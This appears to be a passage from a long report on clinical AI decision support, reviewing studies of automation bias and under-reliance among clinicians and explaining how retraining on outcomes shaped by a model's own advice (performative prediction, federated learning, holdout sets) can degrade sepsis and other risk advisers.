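Experienced doctors also follow wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

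These gaps probably overstate the effect of the advice. The trade outlet Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers acknowledged they had not compared the radiologists' performance with and without AI. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to read, radiologists would have done worse on them anyway. The eardrum images with wrong advice were in fact harder. Participants were right 83% of the time when the advice was right and 25% when it was wrong, a gap of 58 points. But without any advice, they had already scored 67% on the first group of images and 41% on the second, so nearly half the gap had nothing to do with the advice.

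Sánchez (2026) adds in *Augmentation or erosion?* that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. It is hard to tell which way these features bias the result. Radiologists might be more careful with a real patient, but they might also be less suspicious of a system that is wrong once in a hundred cases.

Studies that include unaided performance still find harm. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a team led by Sarah Jabbour found that predictions from systematically biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by over 11 percentage points from baseline, while standard predictions with explanations raised it by over four points. There is also some evidence from practice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as showing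 atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm and prevent clots.

It is less clear how much experience protects users from deferring to wrong advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised false alarms, inexperienced readers called 7 of 30 readings unremarkable, down from 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a skin disease study in which wrong AI assistance did not mislead primary care providers, though people without medical training deferred to it.

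Hedman and colleagues likewise conclude that wrong suggestions did not mislead their most experienced physicians, but their figures suggest otherwise. On the three images with wrong advice, physicians with at least 11 years' experience fell from 56% correct to 36%. They still scored higher than the other groups but lost slightly more points than any of them. The conclusion seems to rest on a ratio of 0.9: for every ten correct answers these physicians kept after wrong advice, they abandoned about nine. The researchers treat a ratio below one as a sign that the advice did not mislead, but a ratio of 0.9 means that these physicians abandoned about 47% of their initially correct answers.

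Training in AI does not reliably prevent the problem either. Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group received the recommendations unaltered, and the other received versions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three cases.

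The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Because only half the cases contained errors, the effect on those cases was presumably larger than the average. The advice was also optional, and about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial shows less about automation bias than its title suggests. It had no group without advice, so some of the difference may come from advice helping the first group rather than harming the second. It also had no untrained group. As Sánchez points out, it therefore shows that training did not prevent the effect, but not whether training reduced it.

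Wrong advice may reduce people's accuracy whether or not it comes from a machine. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice impaired physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, found some sign of a difference. They asked 295 people to tell real faces from synthetic ones, with guidance that was right half the time. Among those who thought the guidance came from AI, people with more positive attitudes to AI did worse, while trust in humans was not related to performance among those who thought it came from humans. This correlation between attitudes and performance does not show that people follow AI more than they follow each other.

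A shared adviser can repeat the same error at every hospital that uses it, while a senior colleague's mistake affects one ward for one shift. It therefore hardly matters to a hospital whether a nurse would have deferred as much to a senior colleague as to the adviser.

### When the adviser is silent

The more serious risk with a sepsis adviser may be omission, where staff fail to act because it gave no alert. Sánchez reports an independent evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals had adopted. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. A nurse who assumed patients were safe when there was no alert would have been wrong about most patients who had sepsis.

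An eye-tracking study suggests that people may search less carefully where AI has marked nothing. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. The sample was small, however, and the researchers had deliberately filled the set with AI errors.

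### Rejecting good advice

In other experiments, clinicians followed advice too little. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) pooled six experiments with more than 300 medical professionals, who read scans, heart tracings and endoscopy images. Most of the simulated advisers were about 80% accurate. When the advice contradicted their first answer, participants switched to it 28% of the time. The researchers conclude that under-reliance was more common and more harmful than over-reliance.

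They also report that "appropriate reliance" was only 28%, which sounds worse than it is. Their formula divides by all cases, but when the person and the adviser were both right throughout, it counts the case as appropriate only if the person's confidence rose. A radiologist who was correct and certain from the start therefore lowers the score. The 28% switching rate is easier to interpret, although it also combines sensible refusals to switch with stubborn ones.

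Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) give another possible example in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They randomised 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4, which newer language models have long since overtaken. Physicians scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians may have rejected good suggestions or asked poor questions, but the trial did not measure which.

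Users can err by following wrong advice or by rejecting right advice, and it is difficult to reduce one error without increasing the other. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* measured how often dermatologists followed right advice separately from how often they resisted wrong advice. Those more inclined to trust technology followed right advice more often but resisted wrong advice less often. A hospital that simply tells its staff to trust the adviser more, or less, should expect fewer mistakes of one kind and more of the other.

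Deferring can be the more accurate policy. The made-up advice on eardrum images was right 86% of the time, while participants scored 75% on average. A participant who always followed the advice would have over-relied on it for some images but made fewer mistakes overall than the average participant.

A nurse deciding whether to follow the adviser needs to know how often it is right when the two disagree. Suppose the nurse is right about 80% of patients and the adviser about 90%, with unrelated errors. They disagree about 26% of patients, and the adviser is right in 69% of those cases. Now suppose the adviser is right about 60% of dialysis patients at hospital C, while the nurse is still right about 80%. They disagree about 44% of these patients, and the adviser is right in 27% of those cases. Always following the advice would therefore improve decisions for most patients but worsen them for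 dialysis patients at hospital C.

Users can therefore make more accurate decisions while losing control over them. A physician who always follows an adviser that is right more often than they are will make fewer mistakes, but is no longer judging the case independently and will not notice when a patient falls outside the group for which the policy works. Physicians may also become less able to notice such cases. Sánchez reports that after four Polish centres introduced AI into colonoscopy, their endoscopists found precancerous growths in 22.4% of procedures done without it, compared with 28.4% before. This is a single study, and other changes over the same months could explain the drop.

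Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, object to judging medical advisers only by reliance, trust and performance on the AI's task, because these measures often fail to capture when the advice is useful. For example, if the sepsis adviser learned the formal definition of sepsis onset, its alert can be correct by that definition but arrive after the nurse has started treatment. A nurse who dismisses the alert would be counted as under-relying on the adviser, even though dismissing it does the patient no harm.

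### Whether people can learn when to trust

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 74 studies that compared people, AI systems and people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It tended to do better than both when people alone outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI when the AI outperformed people.

This standard is demanding, because working with AI can bring large benefits without meeting it. The participants whose accuracy on eardrums rose from 64% to 75% benefited from the advice, but they still fail the standard because the adviser alone would have scored 86%. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 women, which Sánchez summarises, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and had 44% less reading to do.

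Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the 74 studies also underestimate what people can do. They re-examined them all and found that a typical study was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer. People who never find out whether the adviser was right are unlikely to work out when to trust it.

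Berger and colleagues then compared studies with and without such feedback. The combination of person and AI scored 0.17 standard deviations below the better of the two without feedback, and 0.12 above with it. The evidence is weak because the 95% interval for the difference between the two kinds of study runs from just below zero to 0.69. Also, none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so those with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary it directly.

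Feedback is not sufficient. In two experiments, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave 223 physicians a chance to discover that an AI's labels were worthless. In the first, each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with a rare disease. An AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. Whichever label they had, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

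The labels nevertheless influenced whom the physicians treated, and the physicians struggled to learn from the results that both groups responded equally. On average, they rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5. In the second experiment, the physicians also failed to notice that the drug had no effect on anyone.

This can happen to a conscientious doctor. Suppose the doctor treats 24 of the 30 patients labeled "highly sensitive" and 12 of the 30 others. About 18 patients in the first group and about 12 in the second will recover, so the labels seem right. But the first group does better because the doctor trusted the labels and treated more of its patients. To see that the labels are wrong, the doctor has to compare only the treated patients, 70% of whom recover in each group.

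The problem may not be specific to AI. Vinas and colleagues had earlier run the experiment with anonymous internet users, without stressing that the labels came from an AI, and found much the same result. The new result also doesn't contradict Berger and colleagues, who note that people learn poorly from noisy feedback. Hospital feedback is often worse than any in this experiment. If a nurse accepts an alert and the patient receives antibiotics and recovers, nobody may ever find out whether the patient had sepsis.

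Physicians are also slow to notice when an AI adviser becomes less accurate. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 participants, over a third of them final-year medical students, to classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. Its actual accuracy was 90% for the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally zero.

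The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers and the advice was always wrong, so the 58% means that they gave the same answer as the adviser in 42% of the final cases. Anyone who noticed that the advice was always wrong could have answered correctly by choosing the opposite. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked directly.

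Half the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the advice, a common remedy for over-reliance, but this did not help them overall. Their unaided accuracy stayed steady throughout, yet their confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led participants to doubt themselves rather than the AI.

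The results of this experiment may not carry over to subtler faults, because the decline was steep and came within a single session, and in the last block the sound did not match the picture on the screen. But a subtler fault should be harder to notice. In *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) criticize the field more broadly for largely neglecting realistic decisions.

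### Advice from many people

Users have a further reason to defer to an adviser when they know it has learned from many hospitals. Experiments on crowds and algorithms give some idea of how strong that reason might be.

Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, ran three online experiments in which a total of 1,500 participants estimated the number of people in a photograph, received advice and estimated again. A label attributed the advice to either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or "the average guess of 5000 other ...". In the first two experiments the advice was always the correct number, so any difference in how participants treated it came from the label.

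People followed advice more when it was labeled as coming from the algorithm. In the first experiment, the label added about 0.11 to the weight people gave the advice, and another 0.04 when the photograph was hard. In the second, where each person saw advice from both sources, the label added about 0.07 overall, mostly because of the hard photographs.

In the third experiment, half the advice was double the correct number. People gave this bad advice less weight than good advice, by 0.11 for advice attributed to the crowd and by over 0.14 for advice attributed to the algorithm. They relied more on the algorithm's advice overall, but also reduced its weight slightly more when it was wrong.

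Gunaratne, Zalmanson and Nov (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Algorithmic and Crowdsourced Advice*, found a similar preference in a task closer to ordinary life. Users of an online system for retirement saving followed advice more closely when it appeared to come from an algorithm than when it appeared to come from a crowd. Both kinds of advice improved their results.

In the photograph task, people had good reason to adopt the crowd's estimate almost unchanged. Someone with no special skill at counting adds one guess to 5,000 others, so their guess should get about 1/5,001 of the weight. This is true even if everyone tends to make the same mistakes, since that person is as likely to make them as anyone else.

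Neither Bogert and colleagues nor Gunaratne and colleagues tested an algorithm that users knew many organisations had built together, so applying their findings to federated advisers is an inference.

A federated adviser could be described to users both as an algorithm and as a source of many hospitals' experience. Users will probably give it at least as much weight as they give other algorithms. It is an open question whether the number of hospitals increases that weight, but a junior doctor who would overrule an ordinary program might hesitate to overrule one that draws on the experience of twenty hospitals.

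The number of contributors would be a poor guide for that doctor. The 5,000 people in the experiment had supposedly all looked at the same photograph, but nobody at hospitals A and B has examined the patient in hospital C. The nurse has seen her catheter, so the nurse's observation should not count as just one more opinion among many. The sepsis adviser learned from the records of other patients, most of them at hospitals where low blood pressure usually has a different cause.

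Users would also find it harder to recognise bad advice. Someone who sees about 50 people in a photograph can tell that an estimate of 100 is wrong, but an alert for a patient with low blood pressure looks reasonable because in most hospitals it would be. The nurse at hospital C may well have read that the adviser performed very well across all three hospitals. If the nurse reacts as the physicians in the heart-sound experiment seem to have done, having read this will make the nurse's own doubts feel like mistakes.

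The same true statement about the adviser's overall accuracy could therefore encourage staff to defer sensibly at A and too much at C. C could check for over-reliance by asking staff to record a first judgement for a sample of patients, establishing later which of them had sepsis, and counting the eight patterns separately for dialysis patients.

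## Learning from decisions that the advice itself influenced

How far staff follow the advice also affects what the next version of the adviser learns. When alerts prompt nurses to start treatment, the treatment keeps some patients from getting worse, and the hospital's records show that these patients did fairly well as a group. An adviser retrained on those records will give similar patients lower risk estimates. The algorithm that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk went wrong in much the same way, although the extra care in that case came from the hospitals' own habits rather than an adviser's recommendations.

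### How successful treatment hides a risk

Suppose the adviser that hospitals A, B and C share now estimates the risk of septic shock, the most dangerous stage of sepsis. One group of patients has a 40% risk without early treatment, and early treatment halves it. The adviser recommends treatment whenever its estimate is above 30%. Staff follow a share *f* of these recommendations, and nobody treats these patients early without one. The risk that the hospital records is then

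$$0.4\left(1 - \frac{f}{2}\right)$$

which is 24% when *f* is 0.8. If developers retrain the adviser on the latest patients each year, the advice goes back and forth:

| Version | Patients it learned from | Estimated risk | Advice | Risk with this version in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before the adviser | 40% | Treat | 24% |
| 2 | Advised by version 1 | 24% | Don't treat | 40% |
| 3 | Advised by version 2 | 40% | Treat | 24% |

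Out of 1,000 such patients a year, 240 go into shock in the first year, 400 in the second and 240 in the third, although neither the patients nor the disease changes. Without retraining, the figure would stay at 240.

The advice flips only if staff follow it more than half the time. At *f* = 0.4 the recorded risk is 32%, so version 2 still recommends treatment. A hospital that persuades its nurses to stop rejecting good advice could therefore be the one that loses the advice. (The numbers are deliberately stark. On a real ward staff would treat many of these patients anyway, so the recorded risk would move less.)

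Both 40% and 24% are correct. The 40% figure estimates what will happen to patients without treatment, which is what a nurse needs to know when deciding whether to treat. The 24% figure comes from retraining and estimates what happens when the previous version is already guiding their care.

In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) use the term "naive" updating for retraining a model on outcomes that its own advice influenced, without accounting for that influence. They compare it to flu vaccination, where a high risk leads to widespread vaccination, which lowers the risk, and someone who looks only at the new figures might conclude that vaccination is no longer needed. They also show that better statistical methods don't solve the problem. Successive models can get better at predicting outcomes for patients whom no adviser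 has influenced and still predict less and less well in use.

Hospitals often increase treatment gradually as estimated risk rises. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, imagine a person whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% fully treated, where the amount of treatment is proportional to the estimated risk. Suppose treatment reaches full strength at an estimate of 60%. The first estimate is 50%, so the person receives fairly intensive treatment and the risk falls to 17%. Retraining lowers the estimate to 17%, so the person receives less treatment and the risk rises to 39%. With further retraining, the risk falls to 24%, rises to 34%, and gradually settles at 30%.

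This final estimate is accurate, because someone treated as having a 30% risk does end up with a 30% risk. But the person gets half-strength treatment and has nearly twice the risk they had under the first version. Whether the estimates settle depends on how strongly people respond to them. Liley and colleagues proved that the estimates end up swinging between two values if, around the settling point, each extra point on the estimate lowers the recorded risk by a point or more.

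### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this kind of loop a general theory. They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Machine learning usually assumes that data come from a fixed distribution *D*. In performative prediction the distribution depends on the model in use, so they write it as *D*(θ), where θ stands for the model's weights. The performative risk of a model is its average error on the data that it brings about:

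$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Here *Z* is a record and ℓ measures the prediction error on it. ("Risk" in this formula means error, and has nothing to do with danger to patients.)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it brings about returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data that it would itself bring about.

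The stable forecast and the optimal forecast can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is 75%, because forecasting 75% makes the chance 75%. The optimal forecast, which has the lowest average squared error, is about 83%. It is nearly seven points too high, since the chance rises only to about 77%, but its error is slightly smaller than the stable forecast's because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

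A patient would not ask for either stability or optimality. A stable adviser's estimates match the outcomes they lead to, like the 30% above. An optimal adviser makes few errors, possibly because it has made outcomes more predictable, which it can do by making them bad.

In the septic shock example, no estimate is stable. Any estimate above 30% leads to a recorded risk of 24%, and any other estimate leads to 40%. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar case, in which retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

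### Predictions that make themselves true

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, distinguishes self-negating from self-fulfilling loops. A warning that a patient will probably return to hospital is self-negating if it prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. A prediction of death can be self-fulfilling if it leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment.

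Self-fulfilling predictions are harder to catch because the model keeps looking accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives all its end-stage patients radiotherapy and wants to spare some of them the side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and then gives radiotherapy only to patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the best outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is now withholding it from patients it could have helped and giving it to patients who gain little.

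Suppose the two groups are equally large, and that with radiotherapy for everyone, 60% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group survived six months. If the fast group stops getting radiotherapy, its survival falls to 25%, while the slow group still gets it and stays at 60%. Overall survival drops from 50% to 42.5%. But the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.68, because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart, so a committee that checked only the AUC would see the change as a success.

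Retraining makes this worse in a different way from the septic shock case. The next version estimates a 25% chance for patients with fast-growing tumours, which puts them further below any cut-off, so the advice never changes back.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in a simple setting, where doctors previously treated either everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups. If doctors treated no one before and now treat high-risk patients, a falling AUC is a sign of benefit and a rising one a sign of harm. If they treated everyone before and now treat only patients with a good outlook, a rising AUC is again a sign of harm. But if they treated everyone before and now treat only high-risk patients, a rising AUC is a sign of benefit and a falling one a sign of harm. Real treatment histories are more complicated, but the result is enough to refute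 the common assumption that an adviser is safe as long as its accuracy holds up.

They also prove that, in this setting, a model whose estimates match the outcomes both before and after it goes into use has been useless for decisions, because both can match only if nothing changed. Version 1 of the septic shock adviser estimated 40% and the hospital then recorded 24%, a gap that is the benefit of the advice. If a monitoring team treated this gap as a fault and retrained the model to close it, they would also eliminate the benefit.

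More sophisticated tests of accuracy have the same problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the data and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. It also discusses whether such predictors are worth having.

### When hospitals share the loop

With shared learning, the effects of advice at one hospital reach hospitals that never received it. Suppose A adopts the septic shock adviser first and follows every recommendation, so that its recorded risk is 20%. B and C have not yet started using it and still record 40%. If the model learns a single rate for these patients, the average weighted by records is

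0.6 × 20% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.1 × 40% = 28%

The averaged risk is below the 30% threshold, so when B and C switch the adviser on, it recommends against treating patients whose risk is 40%. The staff at A acted correctly, and the records at B and C show the correct risk. The error comes from averaging A's records with those from B and C, and it would not have occurred if A had held less than half the records.

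C could catch the error by testing the new version on its own patients, because the version predicts 28% and C has recorded 40%. But this test works only because C hasn't used the adviser yet. After a year of following good advice, C's records would be as misleading as A's.

Self-fulfilling errors also spread between hospitals. If hospital A stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours while B and C continue, the shared estimate of these patients' chance of survival falls from 40% to 31%. A hospital that offers radiotherapy only to patients with at least a 35% chance would then stop offering it to this group because of deaths that A's policy caused.

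Jin, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Performative Federated Learning*, extended the theory to this situation by giving each site its own distribution, *D_i*(θ), because the same model can change behaviour a lot at one site and little at another. With *p_i* as site *i*'s share of the data, a stable shared model satisfies

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i p_i\, \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D_i(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(\theta; Z)$$

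Each site has a sensitivity, ε_i, which limits how far its data can shift for a given change in the model's weights. The main condition is that the weighted average of these sensitivities is below μ/*L*, where μ measures how sharply the average error curves upwards around its minimum and *L* measures how abruptly the slope of the error can change. Under this condition, exactly one stable model exists, and a version of federated averaging converges to it. If the average sensitivity is above μ/*L*, retraining diverges in some cases. The lower the average sensitivity, the closer the stable model must be to the optimal one.

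Because only the average sensitivity matters, hospitals with low sensitivity can offset one with high sensitivity. Suppose the limit is 0.8, A and B have sensitivities of 0.5, and C has a sensitivity of 3. The weighted average is 0.75, so the shared model settles, even though a model trained on C alone would not be guaranteed to. If A had the sensitivity of 3 and C had 0.5, the average would be 2, which is above the limit.

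These results rest on assumptions that medical advisers often break. The average error must have a single, well-curved minimum, which large neural networks generally lack. Data must also shift gradually as the model changes. A rule such as "treat above 30%" violates this, because moving an estimate from 31% to 29% ends treatment for everyone in the group. Even where the theorem holds, it guarantees only that the model stops changing, and the model may still give bad advice at any particular hospital.

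*Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) relaxes some of these restrictions. It covers systems with two linked layers of learning, such as a model and the settings that govern its training, where each layer can alter the data. Its proof that a unique stable point exists still requires well-curved errors and low average sensitivities, though the paper also reports experiments with neural networks that fall outside the theory.

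In *PROFL*, Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) aim for the optimal model instead. At each step, their method corrects for how the data will respond to a change in the model, and each site has to estimate that response from its own records. The method does not require convexity, but they prove only that it gets near the optimum. They also warn that the effects of bad data at one site could cascade across the network, and they include a filter for the most damaging records.

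Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can settle even when predictions strongly influence outcomes. Adding a penalty for large predictions damps the swings. In Hardt's basic model, the expected outcome is a fixed signal plus β times the current prediction, and retraining with a penalty of δ converges whenever the absolute value of β is less than 1 + δ.

Damping also biases the estimate, though. Suppose the recorded risk is 50% minus 1.25 times the estimate, a response too strong for ordinary retraining to settle. With a penalty of 0.5, retraining settles at an estimate of about 18%, but the recorded risk is then 27%, and the risk without treatment is still 50%. If patients all respond alike, the penalised model still ranks them correctly. That may be enough for recommending videos (Hardt's own example), but not for a nurse who decides whether to treat a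 patient by comparing the estimate with a threshold.

### Keeping some patients out of reach of the advice

A more direct remedy is to leave some patients without advice and retrain on them alone. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues call these patients a holdout set. Doctors treat them as they would if the adviser did not exist, so the patients' records show the risk the adviser is supposed to estimate. In the septic shock example, the risk in the held-out patients' records would stay at 40% and the advice would never flip.

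The group has to be big enough to train a good model and small enough that few people miss out. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimated the best group size for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years, they got 10,271 of 400,000 women, or about 2.6%. A second method gave 13,313.

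The harm to the held-out women seems modest. The paper gives two figures for the share who would develop pre-eclampsia without the score, 2.2% and 2.35%. Compared with the rate its calculation implies for women with the score, these suggest about 15 to 30 additional cases among the 10,271 held-out women. The calculation used synthetic data designed to resemble the original, so the figures are more useful for illustrating the method than for predicting the results of a real programme.

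Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also proved that, in a large enough population, withholding the score from some patients does less total harm than either naive updating or never updating. The proof assumes that the underlying risk drifts over time, that the harm from a score grows with its error, and that going without the score does a finite amount of harm. The proof therefore doesn't apply where it would be unacceptable for even one patient to go without the score.

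Shared learning lets hospitals hold out fewer patients. Under the paper's assumptions about how error shrinks with more data, the best holdout size grows with the square root of the population. One joint group for hospitals A, B and C would then need about 39% fewer patients than three separate groups combined. But this reduction depends on the hospitals having similar patients. If C held out 2.6% of its 1,000 patients, the group would have 26 people, perhaps four or five of them with low blood pressure. Such a group would protect the average estimate but provide almost no information about patients with low blood pressure, for whom C most needs to check the advice.

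The ethical objection to hold-out sets is that a doctor fails a patient by not consulting a useful score that is available. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) take this seriously in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, but argue that hold-out sets are generally necessary. If every doctor always uses the score, naive updates will make it worse for all future patients, including those whose risk it underestimates most. Held-out patients lose the information the score provides, but they can still have any treatment that others can have.

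Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers tend to differ from everyone else, so a model trained on them could serve under-represented groups badly. Choosing patients at random avoids that bias, but it uses people for others' benefit without their agreement. A third option is to hold out whole hospitals or regions. Otherwise, doctors who see some patients' scores may learn to guess the rest, which contaminates the comparison. But holding out whole areas also creates what Chislett and colleagues call "postcode lotteries of care". They add that consent is not enough to justify withholding a score if going without it could seriously harm someone.

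Whether a hospital can justify withholding an adviser from some patients depends largely on how good the adviser is. There is little evidence that existing sepsis models help patients much, so a hospital that withholds one from a random 3% of patients may not be depriving them of anything, and it will find out whether the model works. If an adviser had cut deaths in a trial, withholding it in an emergency like sepsis would be very hard to defend. For advisers between these two cases, a federation can make use of the fact that hospitals rarely adopt software on the same day. If it chose the order of adoption at random, the hospitals that started late would serve as a held-out group for a while without losing anything they already had. This stops working once the last hospital joins.

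### Correcting the records

If holding patients out is unacceptable, developers can try to calculate what would have happened without the advice. One obvious way is to use the patients whom staff left untreated. In the septic shock example, staff treat 800 of 1,000 patients, and 160 of those treated go into shock. Of the 200 untreated patients, 80 go into shock, which gives the right figure of 40%.

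But this correction works only if staff choose whom to leave untreated more or less at random. Suppose nurses reject the advice for the 200 patients who look healthiest, whose untreated risk is 20%. The other 800 then have an untreated risk of 45%, which treatment cuts to 22.5%. The hospital records 220 cases, or 22% of all patients, while the rate among untreated patients is 20%. The correction gives a worse estimate than naive retraining because the nurses used their judgement well. This is why Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues insist that untreated patients who received a score cannot replace a proper holdout set.

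In *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) treat "adviser on" and "adviser off" as two settings and ask when data from one can be used to determine the risk in the other. They show that, without further assumptions, a valid correction requires either a randomised experiment with the adviser or a suitable set of additional variables, measured in both settings, through which the advice affects the outcome. The treatment each patient received is a natural candidate for such a variable, but it has to be recorded, along with whatever the nurses saw that led them to treat one patient and not another. Chislett and colleagues think such recording is often impractical, particularly in Britain's health service. Even with a complete log of treatments, we would not know how far the score had influenced each one.

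Boeken and colleagues also propose a better test for a new version than its accuracy. They define the retraining effect as the average outcome under the new version minus the average outcome under the old one. In the septic shock example, replacing version 1 with version 2 increases the rate of shock by 16 percentage points. Estimating this effect before the switch is hard, and again requires an experiment or the right additional variables.

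Hardt offers a shortcut that needs neither, provided people's response to the estimates is linear and doesn't change. In the example that settled at 30%, the first three estimates were 50%, 17% and 39%. A 33-point fall in the estimate led to a 22-point rise in the next one, so each point added to the estimate must lower the risk by two-thirds of a point. Adding that effect back gives the original 50%. But staff do change how they respond, and Hardt notes that the calculation then no longer isolates the effect of the predictions.

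Liley and colleagues suggest removing the uncertainty by specifying exactly what staff must do at each level of estimated risk. The developers would then know how the advice affects treatment and could subtract that effect. But the system would then be making decisions instead of giving advice. Nurses stay in control because they are free to reject the advice, though this freedom also makes the resulting data hard to interpret.

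Hospitals could preserve that freedom and still learn more by recording what users think before they see the advice. This matters most when the adviser learns from users' decisions. In the eardrum experiment, participants' answers got worse after wrong advice, so training an adviser on the final answers would have reinforced many of its own errors. Their answers improved after correct advice, so training on first answers instead would mean noisier data overall. But the noise would at least be independent of the adviser's mistakes, which are the most important ones to find.

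First judgements help less when the adviser learns from patients' outcomes. Developers could use them to see that the 200 untreated patients had looked healthier from the start, which would warn against the false correction. The figure for the other 800 would still be missing, because staff treated all of them and a first judgement can't show what would have happened without treatment. First judgements may also become less independent over time. After two years with the adviser, a nurse has probably learned which patients it flags, and may start to see them as high-risk before the alert appears.

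## Advice that changes after people have learned to use it

After two years with the sepsis adviser, a nurse has usually learned when its advice is reliable. The nurse may know that it is good for young patients with a fever and poor for patients on dialysis, and so examines the dialysis patients and follows the advice for everyone else. Researchers call this understanding a mental model. It lets people rely on an adviser without checking every case, which they rarely have time to do. But it describes one version of the adviser, and it can become wrong as soon as the hospital installs another version.

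### How a better adviser can lead to worse decisions

Suppose version 1 is right about 80 of every 100 patients, and the 20 it gets wrong are all on dialysis. The nurse examines those 20 and follows the advice for the other 80. If examining a patient always leads to the right decision, all 100 decisions are right.

Version 2 is right about 85 patients, including the 20 on dialysis, but wrong about 15 very old patients. The nurse stopped checking those 15 long ago because version 1 was right about them. The nurse therefore still examines the dialysis patients, for whom the advice is now correct, and follows wrong advice for the 15 very old patients. The adviser's accuracy has risen by five percentage points, but the number of right decisions has fallen from 100 to 85.

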